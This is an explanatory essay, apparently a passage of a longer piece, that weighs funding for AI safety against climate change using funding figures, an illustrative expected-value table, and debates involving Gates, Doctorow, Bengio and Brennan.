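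The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares projects that are unlikely to succeed with ordinary precautions. Wearing a seat belt on a 100-mile drive lowers a person's chance of dying by about one in a million. Engineers also spend years making new nuclear reactors safer, although existing ones very rarely have serious accidents. Kokotajlo argues that it is hard to find a rule that rejects AI safety work without also rejecting such precautions.

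Wearing a seat belt is a poor comparison for a career. One reader noted that an American drives about 10,000 miles a year, so the habit lowers the annual risk of death by about 1 in 10,000, and it takes almost no effort. Making nuclear reactors safer is a better comparison because it is expensive.

Kokotajlo thinks it would be unwise to support a project whose chance of success is many orders of magnitude lower than its supporters believe. To show how extreme Matthews's figure of 10^-66 was, he imagines convincing the US president that you are God by pointing at the White House lawn three times and having a meteorite land there each time. He allows five seconds and a 10-by-10-foot target, and puts the chance of one strike at about 10^-22. But he used a figure for the Earth's surface area that is about 12,000 times too large. The correct chance of a single strike is about 1.4 × 10^-18, which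 is close to our test value of 10^-18.

### How much money does each cause get?

Donors who compare causes usually ask how large the problem is, how much of it extra effort would solve (*tractability*) and how little other people are spending on it (*neglectedness*). Neglectedness matters because the first people to fund a cause can pick the most promising projects, so later money goes to less promising ones.

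Climate change gets far more money than AI safety. Climate Policy Initiative (2026) estimates that the world invested $2.1 trillion in addressing it in 2025. Most of this isn't charity. It includes power plants that companies build for profit and household spending on things like electric cars and heat pumps, which came to $332 billion in 2024. Donations for cutting emissions are a fairer comparison. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates these at between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024, or about 2.1% of all philanthropy.

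The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main donors to AI safety. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025 and will direct about $350 million in 2026 if it keeps up its pace from the first half of the year. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. Together, these three would give about half a billion dollars. With other donors included, $1 billion a year is a reasonable round figure, though it leaves out what AI companies themselves spend on safety.

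### What would another billion dollars do?

The expected benefit of a programme is

lives saved = (cut in existential risk × lives at stake) + lives saved from ordinary harm

Here is an example for an extra $1 billion. The inputs are only illustrative, especially those for ordinary harm, which are invented.

- **Existential risk:** 1% for AI, which is between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, and 1 in 100,000 for climate change, which is Halstead's best guess.
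- **Effect of spending:** Doubling a cause's donations for a year removes one ten-thousandth of its existential risk. This takes $1 billion for AI and $15 billion for climate change.
- **Ordinary harm:** The climate money saves 20,000 people who are already alive, at $50,000 each, through cleaner air and protection from heat. The AI money saves 1,000 people by preventing smaller accidents and attacks.

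The AI money then cuts existential risk by one in a million. This is cautious, since Greaves and MacAskill's assumption implies a cut ten times larger. The climate money cuts the risk by 1 in 15 billion. If only the 8.2 billion people alive now count, the AI money saves 9,200 lives in expectation, 8,200 by reducing existential risk and 1,000 in other ways. The climate money saves 20,000, less than one of them by preventing an existential catastrophe.

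The table changes one assumption at a time. The figure of 10^14 future lives is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, and 60 billion is roughly what Thorstad's model gives if total risk stays at one in six per century.

| Change to the assumptions | Lives at stake | Saved by AI work | Saved by climate work | Which is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 billion | 9,200 | 20,000 | Climate |
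| AI risk is 10% | 8.2 billion | 83,000 | 20,000 | AI |
| Climate work costs $200,000 per life | 8.2 billion | 9,200 | 5,000 | AI |
| None | 60 billion | 61,000 | 20,000 | AI |
| None | 10^14 | 100 million | 27,000 | AI |
| Climate risk is 1 in 1,000 | 10^14 | 100 million | 690,000 | AI |
| AI risk is 1 in a million | 10^14 | 11,000 | 27,000 | Climate |
| AI work *raises* the risk by 1 in a billion | 10^14 | −99,000 | 27,000 | Climate |

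If only people alive now count, work on AI takes priority over work on climate change when the risk from AI is above about 2.3%. AI would therefore come first on the AI experts' median estimate, but climate change would come first on the superforecasters'. This threshold depends on a guess about how much AI risk $1 billion would remove. If it removes a thousandth of the risk instead of a ten-thousandth, the threshold drops to 0.23%, and AI comes first on the superforecasters' estimate too.

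Counting future generations favours AI even when the number of lives is far from astronomical. Under the original assumptions, AI moves ahead once 19 billion lives are at stake, which is less than two centuries' worth at 10 billion per century. With 10^14 lives at stake, AI is far ahead even on Ord's estimate for climate change, which is a hundred times higher than Halstead's. The ranking then depends mostly on whether work on AI does more good than harm, since a net cut in risk of only one in four billion would put it first.

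Bed nets would beat both causes in the first four rows, because a billion dollars' worth would save about 250,000 people.

### Should AI come first?

The case for AI is that it has a much higher estimated existential risk than climate change and gets much less money. One commenter on a rationalist forum argued that if the risk from AI is above 1%, it is the most important existential risk, because no other is that high. Another replied that it might still not be the best one to work on, because the size of the risk has to be multiplied by how much we can change it. In the table, AI doesn't come first if the work makes things worse, even when the risk is high.

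AI safety may also not stay neglected. In July 2026, Chuzeville warned in *AI safety philanthropic capital* of a possible "funding shock" and cited an estimate that donors with about $370 billion in assets could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If $15 billion a year went to AI safety, the next billion would cut the risk by only about 1 in 15 million under the assumptions above, saving an expected 550 of the people alive today, compared with 8,200 at current funding. AI safety would still be well ahead of climate work if 10^14 future lives count.

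The writer Ozy Brennan argues that people who dismiss AI risk because it is uncertain are using a tactic of climate change deniers. Companies and their allies said that nobody could be sure what greenhouse gases, acid rain or damage to the ozone layer would do, so there was no need to act yet. When Brennan asked people who work in AI safety for the chance of human extinction in the next decade, they gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, which is still a probability that people reason about all the time, such as the share of Americans who are in prison.

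This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty before acting. But the comparison with climate change makes the evidence on AI look stronger than it is, since scientists could measure carbon dioxide in the air and work out how it traps heat. Another forum user suggested that sceptics who call the argument Pascalian often share Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about basing laws on untested forecasts, and quoting a higher probability doesn't address that worry.

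A different objection, from one of Brennan's readers, is that critics of longtermism often accept that extinction is fairly likely and doubt that humanity will ever have a vast number of descendants. A high risk of extinction makes such a future less likely, as in Thorstad's model. This weakens the case for putting AI ahead of everything else, but not the case for caring about a 10% chance that everyone dies.

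### Should climate change come first?

Climate change is already killing people and we know many of the remedies, so the case for working on it doesn't depend on extinction. Gates (2025) rejects the "doomsday view" in *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo for that year's UN climate summit, and says that warming "will not lead to humanity's demise". He still thinks every tenth of a degree matters, because a stable climate makes it easier to improve people's lives.

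Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has invested billions of dollars in clean technology. He measures progress by the *green premium*, the extra cost of doing something without emissions. It has fallen to zero or below for solar power, wind power and electric cars, but clean jet fuel still costs more than twice as much as the ordinary kind. He cites this progress as one reason the International Energy Agency has cut its forecast of carbon dioxide emissions in 2040 from 50 billion tonnes to 30 billion over ten years. Donors to AI safety have no comparable measure of progress.

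But Gates also argues that we should treat climate change, disease and poverty in proportion to the suffering they cause, and that disease and poverty cause more of it. He cites a University of Chicago study in which accounting for expected economic growth in poor countries cut projected deaths from climate change by more than half. He also describes a poor country that banned synthetic fertiliser to reduce emissions, after which harvests collapsed and food prices soared. By this standard, some climate projects are excellent, but the money for others should go to vaccines instead.

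Four days after the memo came out, Justin Worland reported in TIME that it had "ignited a firestorm" (Worland, 2025). The competition Gates describes is real for foreign aid. According to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026), aid from rich countries fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record. When a budget shrinks that fast, a government that protects its climate projects has to cut more from other areas, such as health.

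Gates's approach works well for harms we can count, but it gives little weight to unlikely disasters. A donor who spent only in proportion to present suffering would have spent nothing on searching for large asteroids, and would spend very little on AI, whatever the chance that it kills everyone in the future.

### Doctorow's side bet

Some people refuse to choose between work on climate change and work on AI. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow debated AI in Montreal in April 2026 with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio argued that it would be wildly irresponsible not to guard against the possibility of superhuman AI. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Doctorow compares this argument to Pascal's wager and asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, the world has already spent $1.4 trillion trying to build such a system. If it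 spends trillions more and fails, believers can still say that it needs to spend more.

This objection is stronger against investors than against Bengio. The $1.4 trillion went into building AI, and someone who fears superhuman AI would be glad if the attempt failed. Still, people who worry about AI should be able to say what evidence would make them worry less. Doctorow also doubts that current methods will ever produce intelligence, but AI can be dangerous without meeting his definition of it, as were the agents that broke into Hugging Face three months later.

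Doctorow then proposes a side bet in which he and Bengio build international "digital public goods" together now. Bengio wants these as protection against AI. Doctorow thinks large corporations are already artificial life forms that have escaped human control, and that the way to fight them is to build free, open and transparent software that no company or government can switch off. If superhuman AI still looks like a threat afterwards, Doctorow promises to help Bengio fight it.

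This is sensible where their aims overlap. Software that outsiders can inspect would be useful whether the main danger comes from companies or from AI. But the order matters if AI is advancing quickly, because Bengio would have to wait for Doctorow to beat the corporations. Some of their aims may also conflict. Making powerful AI free for anyone to modify would weaken the big companies, but it would also help terrorists.

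### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation and treating some groups unfairly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

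The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It didn't appear in the larger third experiment, so it may have been chance.

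The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out people's other worries. They can't measure the effect of years of news coverage, and the participants weren't deciding how to spend a budget. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the findings don't show what happens to funding and regulation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats claims of distraction as false by default, which is a stronger position than this evidence supports.

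*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version of the complaint that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms, in which the warnings create hype, the hype attracts investment, and the investment draws attention away from those harms. But the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings, and more investment needn't mean less attention to harm. The paper finds it more plausible that technology executives distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

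Concern about AI probably doesn't take money away from most climate spending. A family that buys a heat pump wouldn't otherwise have given the money to AI researchers, and an engineer who designs wind turbines may not have skills that AI research needs. The two causes compete when the same person could fund either, and some donors have already made that choice. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away about $34 million in 2025, and 86% of it went to AI.
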